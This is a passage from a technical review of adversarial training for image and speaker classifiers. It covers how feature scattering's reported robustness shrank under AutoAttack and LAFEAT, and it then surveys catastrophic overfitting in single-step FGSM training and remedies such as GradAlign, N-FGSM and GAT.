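The loss on a scattered image is still a lower bound on the worst loss within the budget, but the attack isn't designed to make that bound tight. The weight gradient is also harder to justify. When an attack maximises L, Danskin's theorem allows the update to ignore how the best perturbation changes with the weights. Feature scattering maximises a different objective, so that change generally affects the loss, but Zhang and Wang's update still ignores it and treats the perturbed images as fixed data.

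### Reported accuracy

Zhang and Wang trained a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Feature scattering used one attack step, while the Mądry baseline used seven. They also compared it with bilateral adversarial training, their earlier method that perturbs both images and labels.

Their CW attack is PGD with a margin loss in place of cross-entropy. A margin loss depends on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one. For the 20-step attacks, the evaluation script, *fs_eval.py*, makes a single run from a random start with steps of 2/255. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

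| Data set | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bilateral | 91.2 | 70.7 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
| SVHN | Mądry | 93.9 | 68.4 | 47.9 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| SVHN | Bilateral | 94.1 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 50.3 | – | 48.9 |
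| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mądry | 59.9 | 28.5 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bilateral | 68.2 | 60.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 | – | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 30.6 |

Making a model more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, but feature scattering beat the Mądry baseline on both measures on all three data sets. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes and a tenth as many training images for each, feature scattering's clean accuracy was 14 points higher.

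Besides using a different attack, feature scattering trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 100 for the baseline. It also used label smoothing of 0.5, which trains the network to give the correct class only about half the probability and spread the rest over the wrong classes. One NeurIPS reviewer called this very large and said they had not seen so much smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

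### What each part contributed

Zhang and Wang then changed the perturbation and kept the rest of their CIFAR-10 recipe, including the smoothing. The "labelled" version takes one step that increases the classification loss. The "own copy" version matches each clean image only to its own perturbed copy, and the "uniform" version matches it equally to every perturbed copy in the batch.

| Perturbation during training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
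| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 95.3 | 75.7 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Labelled | 86.9 | 64.4 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Feature distance, own copy | 87.4 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Feature distance, uniform | 90.0 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Feature distance, optimal transport | 90.0 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

One reviewer observed that feature scattering combines two ideas, an attack without labels and an attack that couples the images. The own-copy version separates them, because it uses no labels and its attack objective is a sum of one term per image. It beat the labelled version by 1.5 points under PGD-100 and by 0.3 under CW-100. Replacing own-copy matching with optimal transport added 12.6 and 10.0 points. On these figures, nearly all of the gain came from the matching rather than from removing labels, although label leaking was the first problem that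 Zhang and Wang raised. The labelled version showed no sign of leaking, since its accuracy was far lower under FGSM than on clean images.

Under uniform matching, the attack on each image depends on the rest of the clean batch, because it pushes every copy away from the average direction of the clean logits. Uniform matching scored about the same as own-copy matching under the multi-step attacks, so coupling alone was not enough to improve robustness against them.

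Zhang and Wang concluded that feature scattering was the main source of the improvement. But the labelled version reached 54.5% under PGD-100, compared with 44.8% for the Mądry baseline, even though it was trained with a weaker, single-step attack. About ten of the 24 points between the baseline and feature scattering were therefore gained without using features or matching in the attack, probably through longer training and label smoothing.

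Training on random noise alone gave a stranger result: with Zhang and Wang's recipe, the network had 29.9% accuracy under PGD-20. Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on random noise gave no protection against adversarial examples, and Zhang and Wang's own network with standard training had 0.0% accuracy under the same attack. Extending the attack to 100 steps lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Something in the recipe apparently made PGD less effective, whatever perturbation the network trained on.

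Zhang and Wang also replaced Sinkhorn's algorithm with IPOT, another approximate solver for optimal transport. The results were similar, though slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 67.3% under PGD-100 and 56.9% under CW-100, compared with 68.6% and 60.6% with Sinkhorn's algorithm. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, accuracy under CW-100 dropped by 2.4 and 1.3 points.

### Warning signs

A network with a well-behaved loss surface should be about as accurate under 100 steps of PGD as under 20. The Mądry baseline was, losing 1.9 points on SVHN. Feature scattering fell from 62.9% to 52.0% on the same dataset, and its lead over the baseline shrank from 15 points to 6. So for at least a tenth of the SVHN test images, the 100-step attack found a harmful perturbation that the 20-step attack had missed.

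The larger problem was that feature scattering's score depended heavily on the attack's loss. On CIFAR-100, it scored 46.2% under PGD-100 but 30.6% under CW-100. Both attacks search the same set of allowed images with the same number of steps, so PGD must have missed a successful perturbation on at least 15.6% of the test images. The baseline scored slightly higher under CW than under PGD, so feature scattering's lead shrank from 24 points under PGD to less than 8 under CW. On CIFAR-10, feature scattering's score dropped 8 points from PGD-100 to CW-100. A NeurIPS reviewer called that gap suspicious, since the two attacks normally agree by 100 steps.

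In the submitted version, black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, which gave the reviewers another reason to suspect gradient masking. Zhang and Wang explained that they had entered white-box results in the black-box table by mistake. In the corrected table, CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 89% when the attacks came from an undefended network, and 80% to 82% when they came from a second network trained with feature scattering. These figures are higher than the white-box ones, as expected. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores after the correction, although one of them remained uneasy that nobody had noticed the error before submission.

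On their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) took the black-box and white-box results together as proof that the gain was real and not due to gradient masking. That claim is too strong, because the corrected table removes one warning sign but doesn't explain why accuracy depended so heavily on the attack's loss and number of steps.

The reviewers also criticised the additional tests. Zhang and Wang had repeated the attacks five times and reported the run with the lowest overall accuracy. One reviewer pointed out that the correct method is to take the worst outcome for each image separately. If each of the five runs fooled the model on a different tenth of the images, accuracy would be 90% in every run, but the model would have withstood all five attacks on only half the images. Another reviewer thought that the one gradient-free attack Zhang and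 Wang had tried was weak.

Feature scattering depended heavily on label smoothing. Without it, the method had 35.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the Mądry baseline's 44.8%. With smoothing of 0.5, its accuracy rose to 68.4%, while the baseline's rose only to 46.1%. Zhang and Wang's explanation was that scattering makes the features more diffuse, so the labels should be more diffuse too. The figures are consistent with that, but also with the possibility that scattering and smoothing together make the gradient less useful to PGD. An attack that does not depend on the same gradients would help distinguish the two explanations.

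Zhang and Wang released their code and a trained CIFAR-10 network, which made such tests possible. Stronger attacks soon lowered the network's accuracy much further.

### Speaker recognition

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tried feature scattering on a network that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. They attacked the sound waveform and gave every multi-step training method ten attack steps, so feature scattering no longer had fewer steps than PGD training. Accuracy in per cent was:

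| Training attack | Clean | PGD-40 | CW-40 | 40-step feature scattering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 97.30 | 75.55 | 75.34 | 96.35 |
| Feature scattering | 96.12 | 53.19 | 32.54 | 96.47 |
| Cross-entropy, scattering and margin loss combined | 97.68 | 78.84 | 78.52 | 96.67 |

Feature scattering alone did much worse than PGD training, and its PGD and CW results differed by more than 20 points. PGD training protected the network almost completely against feature scattering attacks, but training on feature scattering gave much less protection against PGD. Pal and colleagues suggested that the transport distance pushes a recording towards an unspecified class and does not directly widen the margin between classes. Training on the combined attack beat PGD training by about three points, so scattering may still help alongside a loss that uses the labels, although the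 margin loss could account for part of the gain.

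## What stronger attacks showed, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, on the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Wang had released with their feature scattering paper. Zhang and Wang had reported 60.6% robust accuracy under a 100-step attack on a margin loss. AutoAttack reduced this to 36.64%, but lowered the robust accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues by only three points. These results put feature scattering well behind plain PGD training, though it had earlier seemed much better.

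| Training method | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PGD | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| Triplets | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 | 2.62 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 | 32.04 |

Feature scattering still gives some protection, since a network with standard training scores about zero at this budget. Its network was 2.8 points more accurate than the PGD-trained network on clean images, but its robust accuracy was 7.4 points lower. The PGD-trained network has 34 layers and the feature-scattering network has 28, so the training methods may not account for the whole difference. Triplet training, which used ordinary PGD as its attack, kept its lead.

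The prototype method's drop to 0.28% may not apply to the version with adversarial training, because Croce and Hein probably tested a different network. Mustafa and colleagues had claimed 46.7%, not 32.32%, for their adversarially trained network, which had a clean accuracy of 91.9%.

Wei Xu and Haichao Zhang, a co-inventor of feature scattering, developed adversarial interpolation training. It changes each training image, within the budget, so that its features in the network move closer to those of another image, and adjusts the label accordingly. ICLR 2020 rejected their paper. Their published accuracy was eight points higher than feature scattering's, but under AutoAttack the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

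### Which changes to the attack mattered

Croce and Hein also ran simpler attacks on the same networks, and the results show roughly what accounts for the drop in robust accuracy. In the first four rows below, each attack had 100 steps and five random starts, and an image counted as robust only if all five attempts failed. Croce and Hein designed the logit-ratio loss for AutoAttack.

| Attack | Plain PGD | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Prototype loss |
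| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of ε/4 | 44.83 | 66.79 | 71.42 | 13.79 |
| PGD, margin loss, steps of ε/4 | 45.82 | 55.30 | 66.61 | 14.75 |
| PGD, margin loss, steps of 2ε | 47.47 | 48.59 | 57.87 | 4.42 |
| APGD, logit-ratio loss, any wrong class | 46.03 | 48.96 | 49.40 | 4.54 |
| APGD, logit-ratio loss, nine target classes in turn | 44.28 | 37.29 | 37.54 | 1.13 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 36.64 | 36.45 | 0.28 |

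Across the attacks, results for the PGD-trained network vary by less than four points, while those for feature scattering vary by 30.

The second row nearly repeats Zhang and Wang's own strongest test, which also used a margin loss and 100 steps, apparently of the same size. The main difference is that Croce and Hein took the worst of five attempts for each image, as a NeurIPS reviewer had asked Zhang and Wang to do. That alone seems to have lowered the score from 60.6% to 55.3%.

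Larger steps lowered accuracy by another 6.7 points. A step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one end, so the search keeps jumping between extremes. Against the PGD-trained network, this works slightly worse than taking smaller steps. Croce and Hein likened it to an informed random search. They thought the defences it worked best against had probably changed the loss surface so that ordinary gradient steps no longer increased the loss effectively, but they did not test this.

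Targeting specific wrong classes lowered feature scattering's score the most. It scored 48.96% against an untargeted attack, which could produce any wrong class, and 37.29% against a targeted attack that tried nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted attack gets nine runs and the untargeted one five, but the extra runs are unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the same switch lowered the PGD-trained network's score by less than two points.

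Feature scattering kept 59.12% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 64.42% under APGD on cross-entropy, which has full access to the network. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is usually a warning sign of gradient masking. The PGD-trained network showed the normal order, with 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.75% under APGD. On the feature-scattering network, the gradient of cross-entropy was of little use to an attacker, but gradients of other losses worked well. The targeted attack, which follows one of those gradients, did far more damage than Square Attack.

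The prototype network is a simpler case because attacking it required no special loss. Ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, with enough steps and restarts, cut its accuracy from the published 32.32% to 13.79%, and steps of 2ε cut it to 4.39%.

### Attacks through the inner layers

All of these attacks look only at the network's output. In 2021 Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, published an attack that also takes gradients from the layers in between. It changes pixels within the usual budget, and works as follows:

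1. Freeze the network and attach a small classifier to each of its residual blocks, the groups of layers from which such networks are built. The classifier averages each channel over the image and applies one linear layer. Train it on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose one block. The last but one was usually the weakest, although in the prototype network it was the sixth from the end.
3. Run a version of PGD on a weighted mix of that block's logits and the network's own, and try several weights. The attack first divides each set of logits by the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, so that cross-entropy cannot round to zero.
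4. Whenever the inner classifier already gives a wrong answer, follow the network's own output alone.
5. Show the final image to the original network. The inner classifiers only guide the search, and do not count towards the score.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the correct class always scores 2.5, while a wrong class's score depends on a pixel change δ through two inner features, max(0, 1 + 10δ) and max(0, 1 − 10δ), which the last layer adds. Between δ = −0.1 and δ = 0.1 the sum is always 2, so the loss is flat around the clean image and PGD started anywhere in that range does not move. But the first feature rises quickly as δ increases. An attack that increases this feature can reach δ = 0.2, where the two features are 3 and 0, the wrong class scores 3, and the network misclassifies the image.

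Yu and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. They first attacked single blocks of networks trained with seven defences, including feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the prototype loss, and ignored the networks' output. Images that fooled an early block very often fooled the whole network. They concluded that a flat loss with respect to the input "does not necessarily entail flat latent features".

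They then ran the full attack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences. Thirteen of them, including TRADES and a plain PGD-trained network, scored 0.1 to 9.0 points below their published figures. The table lists the seven that lost more, with the PGD-trained network for comparison. PGD-100 is 100 steps on cross-entropy, and the last column is the version of Yu and colleagues' attack that takes the most computation.

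| Defence | Published | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PGD | 53.29 | 52.32 | 49.21 | 49.09 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.77 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 69.01 | 36.64 | 35.94 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.14 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23 | 59.93 | 34.22 | 33.33 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.09 |
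| Manifold regularization | 77.68 | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32 | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The drop for neural level sets was smaller than it looks. Croce and Hein gave the published figure as 43.17%, which would make the drop about three percentage points rather than 40.

Manifold regularization adds a penalty meant to make the loss surface smooth around each image. The network's accuracy was 77.68% under PGD but fell to almost zero under the stronger attacks. It is the clearest case in the table of a network that appears robust under a standard attack but isn't robust to stronger ones.

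But AutoAttack, which doesn't use the network's inner features, had already exposed nearly all of this inflation. Using inner features lowered feature scattering's score by a further 0.7 points and adversarial interpolation's by 1.3. The inflated figures are therefore evidence against standard PGD as a test, but only weak evidence that the trouble lay in the hidden layers. Yu and colleagues provided better evidence for inner features by switching parts of their attack on and off. With the new loss, shrinking steps and multiple targets, but no inner features, the attack beat AutoAttack on nine of 14 defences. Adding inner features raised this to all 14. The standard version of the attack also needs less computation, at most 6,000 forward passes per image compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

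*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already reported that the hidden layers of PGD-trained networks remain highly vulnerable to direct attack. To test whether training these layers to resist attack would help, Yu and colleagues attached classifiers to the inner blocks and trained them adversarially along with the output. Accuracy under their strongest attack on these networks rose from 41.05% to 41.26%, and clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%. They considered the robustness gain revealing, but a difference of 0.2 points between two single networks could easily be chance.

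AutoAttack's figures are also upper limits. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021) split adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for good combinations. The search outperformed AutoAttack across 24 defences, which weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate the design of such attacks.

### Why the published figures were too high

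Vanishing gradients are the best-tested explanation, but only for another defence. With z for the logits and p for the probabilities, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

−(1 − p(correct)) · ∇z(correct) + [ sum over the wrong classes i of p(i) · ∇z(i) ]

Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero when the network is confident enough. Croce and Hein showed this by rescaling the logits of the neural level sets network. Changing the loss also made the attack stronger. The network's accuracy under PGD was 78.94% with the cross-entropy loss but 40.28% with the margin loss, almost the same as under AutoAttack.

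Feature scattering doesn't fit this pattern. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss closed only 11.5 points of the 30-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack, and 5 points of the 35-point gap for adversarial interpolation. The rounding problem also requires extreme confidence, which Zhang and Wang's heavy label smoothing discourages. When the correct class has a probability of about one half, the coefficients in the formula are far from zero.

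Label smoothing may have weakened PGD in another way. Suppose the network has learned its smoothed labels exactly, with 0.5 on the correct class and the other half spread evenly over nine wrong ones. The formula then puts a weight of 0.5 on lowering the correct logit but only about 0.056 on raising each wrong one, so the attack pushes away from the correct class without favouring any wrong class. A margin loss puts its full weight on raising the highest wrong logit, and a targeted attack tries the wrong classes one after another. This would explain the order of the results in feature scattering's column, where each more narrowly targeted attack lowered accuracy further. The explanation is a conjecture, and Croce and Hein did not vary the smoothing.

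Two other sets of figures support this. The smoothed network's 36.64% under AutoAttack is close to the 35.3% that Zhang and Wang measured without smoothing, which suggests that smoothing helped only against PGD. However, the unsmoothed network might also do worse under AutoAttack, so the match could be a coincidence. Zhang and Wang's earlier method, bilateral adversarial training, also alters the labels but does not match images across the batch. Croce and Hein tested two of its networks, whose accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.35% and from 66.9% to 26.93%. This kind of inflation therefore doesn't require optimal transport. Bilateral training, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation all alter the labels.

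Training on single-step attacks does not by itself produce a 24-point error. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a network on single FGSM-style steps, and in the re-evaluations AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only from 46.06% to 43.21%, about the same fall as for PGD training. Using more steps may not fix the problem with feature scattering. Pal and colleagues trained a speaker recognition network with ten steps, and its scores under PGD and the margin loss still differed widely. Neither comparison isolates the number of steps, since the networks, the data and other parts of the training also differed.

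A simple experiment could separate these causes: networks would be trained using feature scattering with and without smoothing, and with one step and several, and each would then be tested with AutoAttack. No one appears to have published this experiment.

### Was optimal transport ever an advantage?

Zhang and Wang's strongest argument for using the whole batch was that optimal transport beat own-copy matching by ten points, 60.6% to 50.6%, under the 100-step margin attack. They ran that comparison with only PGD and the margin attack. Croce and Hein later tested the released optimal-transport network, but not the own-copy one, and found its true robustness was at least 24 points below its accuracy under the margin attack. With an error that large, the ten-point lead doesn't establish which network was more robust. If the own-copy network lost three points under AutoAttack, as plain PGD training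 did, its accuracy would be about 48%, 11 points above optimal transport. If it lost the same proportion of its accuracy as the released network, it would have about 31%, six points below optimal transport.

Nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on the own-copy network, or on the versions with uniform matching and labelled attacks. Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Mustafa and colleagues do not appear to have published replies to the re-evaluations. Zhang and Wang said in 2019, before AutoAttack existed, that gradient masking did not explain their gains.

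## Single-step attacks and why training on them collapses, 2020 to 2026

Feature scattering and several later methods that couple the images in a batch find their perturbations with one gradient step. How much damage one step can do depends on the network, so it changes during training. Early in training, one step is often nearly as effective as ten steps. Later, it can become almost useless within a single epoch, while the network still resists the attack it trains on.

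### Two ways to resist one step

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere there. A network that resists FGSM then resists every other attack of the same size too.

But a network can also lower its FGSM loss by bending the surface until the step lands somewhere harmless. Training measures the loss only where the step lands, so it cannot tell the two solutions apart. Here is an example with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The first row gives the distance moved in the FGSM direction, and the others give the loss at that distance:

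| Distance moved, t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear loss, 0.2 + 0.1t | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Curved loss, 0.2 + 0.1t(8 − t) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Both losses rise at the clean image, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels in both cases. On the curved surface, it ends at a loss of 0.2, as if there had been no attack. PGD with steps of 2 stops at the peak, where the loss is 1.8 and the correct class has a probability of 17%. The curved surface also has the lower training loss, so if anything FGSM training favours it.

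### The random start

Most researchers had dismissed FGSM training as ineffective when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with one small change. They started the step from a random point inside the budget:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(gradient of L at x + η) ), with η drawn evenly from −ε to +ε

Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start in 2017, but with more restricted noise and a shorter step. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

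| Training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Wong and colleagues named the failure behind the two zeros catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting FGSM. Ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test images, but here PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images as well, which makes the collapse easy to detect. They ran five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. With early stopping, the run that started at the clean image kept 38.86% robust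 accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

Wong and colleagues described their method as just as effective as PGD training. In their table, when both methods used the same speed improvements, theirs was 4.6 points less robust but took 12 minutes instead of 69. Its robustness was genuine, at least on MNIST. For a small network there, an exact solver, whose results gradient masking can't inflate, proved that 96.8% of test images were safe at a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

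They attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from the clean image changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so the network may learn to resist only those values. Consistent with this, the perturbations that PGD found against a collapsed network tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the budget.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They ran PGD training but pushed every pixel of the final perturbation to one end of its range, so the network never trained on the values in between, just as in FGSM training. It still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM.

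They also found that the random start only postpones the trouble. It raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was again zero. In their view it helps because clipping shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this length is 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM. It is exactly 8 with α = 16, the step size at which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed. If length is what matters, FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness should do equally well, and it did. With early stopping in all three cases, FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

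To follow the collapse itself, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point nearby. A locally linear loss gives 1, and unrelated gradients give about 0. In one FGSM run, the following happened around epoch 23:

- accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%
- accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%
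- gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05

Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in this way. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Attempts to trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks failed.

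Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for each image:

λ · [ 1 − cos( gradient of L at x, gradient of L at x + η ) ]

The penalty compares an image only with a noisy copy of itself, so the loss remains per-sample. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets as large as 32/255. However, computing the weight update requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM.

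### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided the collapse without this extra computation. They treated the noise as a change to the training image, not as part of the attack, so they saw no reason to keep it within the budget. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

x′ = x + η + α · sign(gradient of L at x + η), with η drawn evenly from −k to +k

Usually α = ε and k = 2ε, and the method does not clip the result to the budget. With ε = 8, a pixel at 100 might receive noise of +11 and a step of +8, which takes it to 119. A random start with clipping would stop it at 108. When the noise is strong, clipping removes much of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to plain noise.

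N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy in a third of the training time. Its perturbations are also much larger than those of random-start FGSM. If the gradient's sign is independent of the noise, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(k²/3 + α²), or 12.2 levels for ε = 8, compared with 7.1 for random-start FGSM. So avoiding the collapse does not require a short perturbation, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had shown that shortening it can be enough.

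Making the perturbation larger does not help by itself. Without noise, FGSM collapsed even with long steps. With noise of k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise left the loss surface about as smooth as GradAlign did, but they did not fully explain why. The noise also needed some tuning. For example, they raised k to 4ε for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

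Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment, kept only the noise on the images, and still avoided the collapse. This suggests that at least part of GradAlign's effect comes from exposing the network to noisy images.

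### Guided adversarial training

Another approach is to make the single step a better attack. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, used the network's output on the clean image to choose the direction. Their test-time attack, GAMA, maximises

−p_y(x′) + [ largest p_j(x′) among the wrong classes j ] + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

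where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities and y is the correct class. The first two terms are a margin loss. The third rewards any change in the output, and its weight λ shrinks to zero during the attack, so the last steps increase only the margin.

The gradient of the squared term weights each class by how much its probability has already changed. Suppose the starting noise lowers cat from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises dog from 0.30 to 0.38 and truck from 0.10 to 0.12. The squared term then weights dog four times as heavily as truck. The gradient of cross-entropy doesn't depend on the clean output. Against the wide TRADES network, one run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 53.29%, almost as low as the 53.18% under the full AutoAttack.

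Guided adversarial training (GAT) builds the squared term into both the attack and the training loss. It adds noise of a fixed size and random sign to each pixel, takes one step that increases

cross-entropy at x′ + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

and clips the result to the budget. The training loss has the same two parts and uses both clean and perturbed images. In every other iteration, the attack leaves out the squared term for variety. GAT resembles adversarial logit pairing, but it compares probabilities instead of logits and uses the comparison in the attack too. Each image is still compared only with its own copy, so both objectives are per-sample.

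Sriramanan and colleagues reported these CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks:

| Training | Clean | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, random start | 82.83 | 46.03 | 43.12 |
| GAT | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| PGD | 82.67 | 46.96 | 44.57 |
| TRADES | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |

GAT led TRADES by about a point under PGD-500 but trailed it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell 5.8 points from PGD-500 to AutoAttack, more than the other methods' did but far less than feature scattering's. GAT trains with only one attack step, but it beat multi-step PGD training by 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

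With its default settings, GAT collapsed at larger budgets, as did nuclear-norm training, a later batch-coupled method from the same group. When de Jorge and colleagues added either method's penalty to N-FGSM, they saw no collapse. At 10/255, GAT alone reached 43.34% accuracy under PGD, N-FGSM alone 41.56%, and the combination 44.97%, so a smoothness penalty and strong noise seem to help in partly different ways.

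MultiGrad, which Golgooni and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes the input gradient at several random points around each image before taking its step. Computing the extra gradients takes more time, and in tests by de Jorge and colleagues, MultiGrad did not prevent the collapse in every setting.

### Abnormal examples and early layers

On a strongly curved loss surface, the single step can overshoot so far that the loss ends up below its value on the clean image. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, called the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and found that their number was closely tied to the collapse. They added a penalty based on the number of these examples and how much the perturbation changes the network's outputs on them. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial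 Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, a few abnormal examples appear before the collapse, when the surface is only slightly distorted.

The count of abnormal examples describes the network's output. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the damage inside the network. Throughout single-step training, they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time (layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and measured how much the loss changed. The earlier layers were more prone to distortion, which fits the result from the four-filter network, where the damage was in the only convolutional layer.

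One proposed explanation for the collapse is that the network relies on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", cues that work against the training attack but give no protection against stronger ones. The proposed remedy perturbs the weights during training, by different amounts in different layers, to prevent the network from relying on these cues.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a different underlying mechanism at the feature level, in which the network forgets cross-class features, the ones that several classes share. After the collapse, a score for how much the network used these features had fallen to 2.1. But robustness fell at the same time, and a network that has switched to shortcuts would also stop using its earlier features, so the forgetting could equally be a result of the collapse.

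### SORA

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The pattern reversed when they stepped against the gradient's sign. They called this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists the perturbation sizes used in training but is weak in between, like the curved loss in the example above. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, had already cited an earlier finding that training always at the maximum size causes the overfitting.

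A fixed perturbation size cannot be the whole cause, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD training also used only maximum-size perturbations and did not collapse. Teymourian and colleagues make a somewhat broader claim, blaming large, fixed perturbations that vary little in size or direction.

Their warning signal, PertAlign, is

cos( gradient of L at x + η, gradient of L at x + η + δ )

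where δ is the attack step. The attack computes the first gradient anyway. The second comes almost free from the weight update, which already sends gradients back through the network and only has to continue one layer further, to the pixels. GradAlign's penalty, by contrast, requires an extra gradient and a derivative of it.

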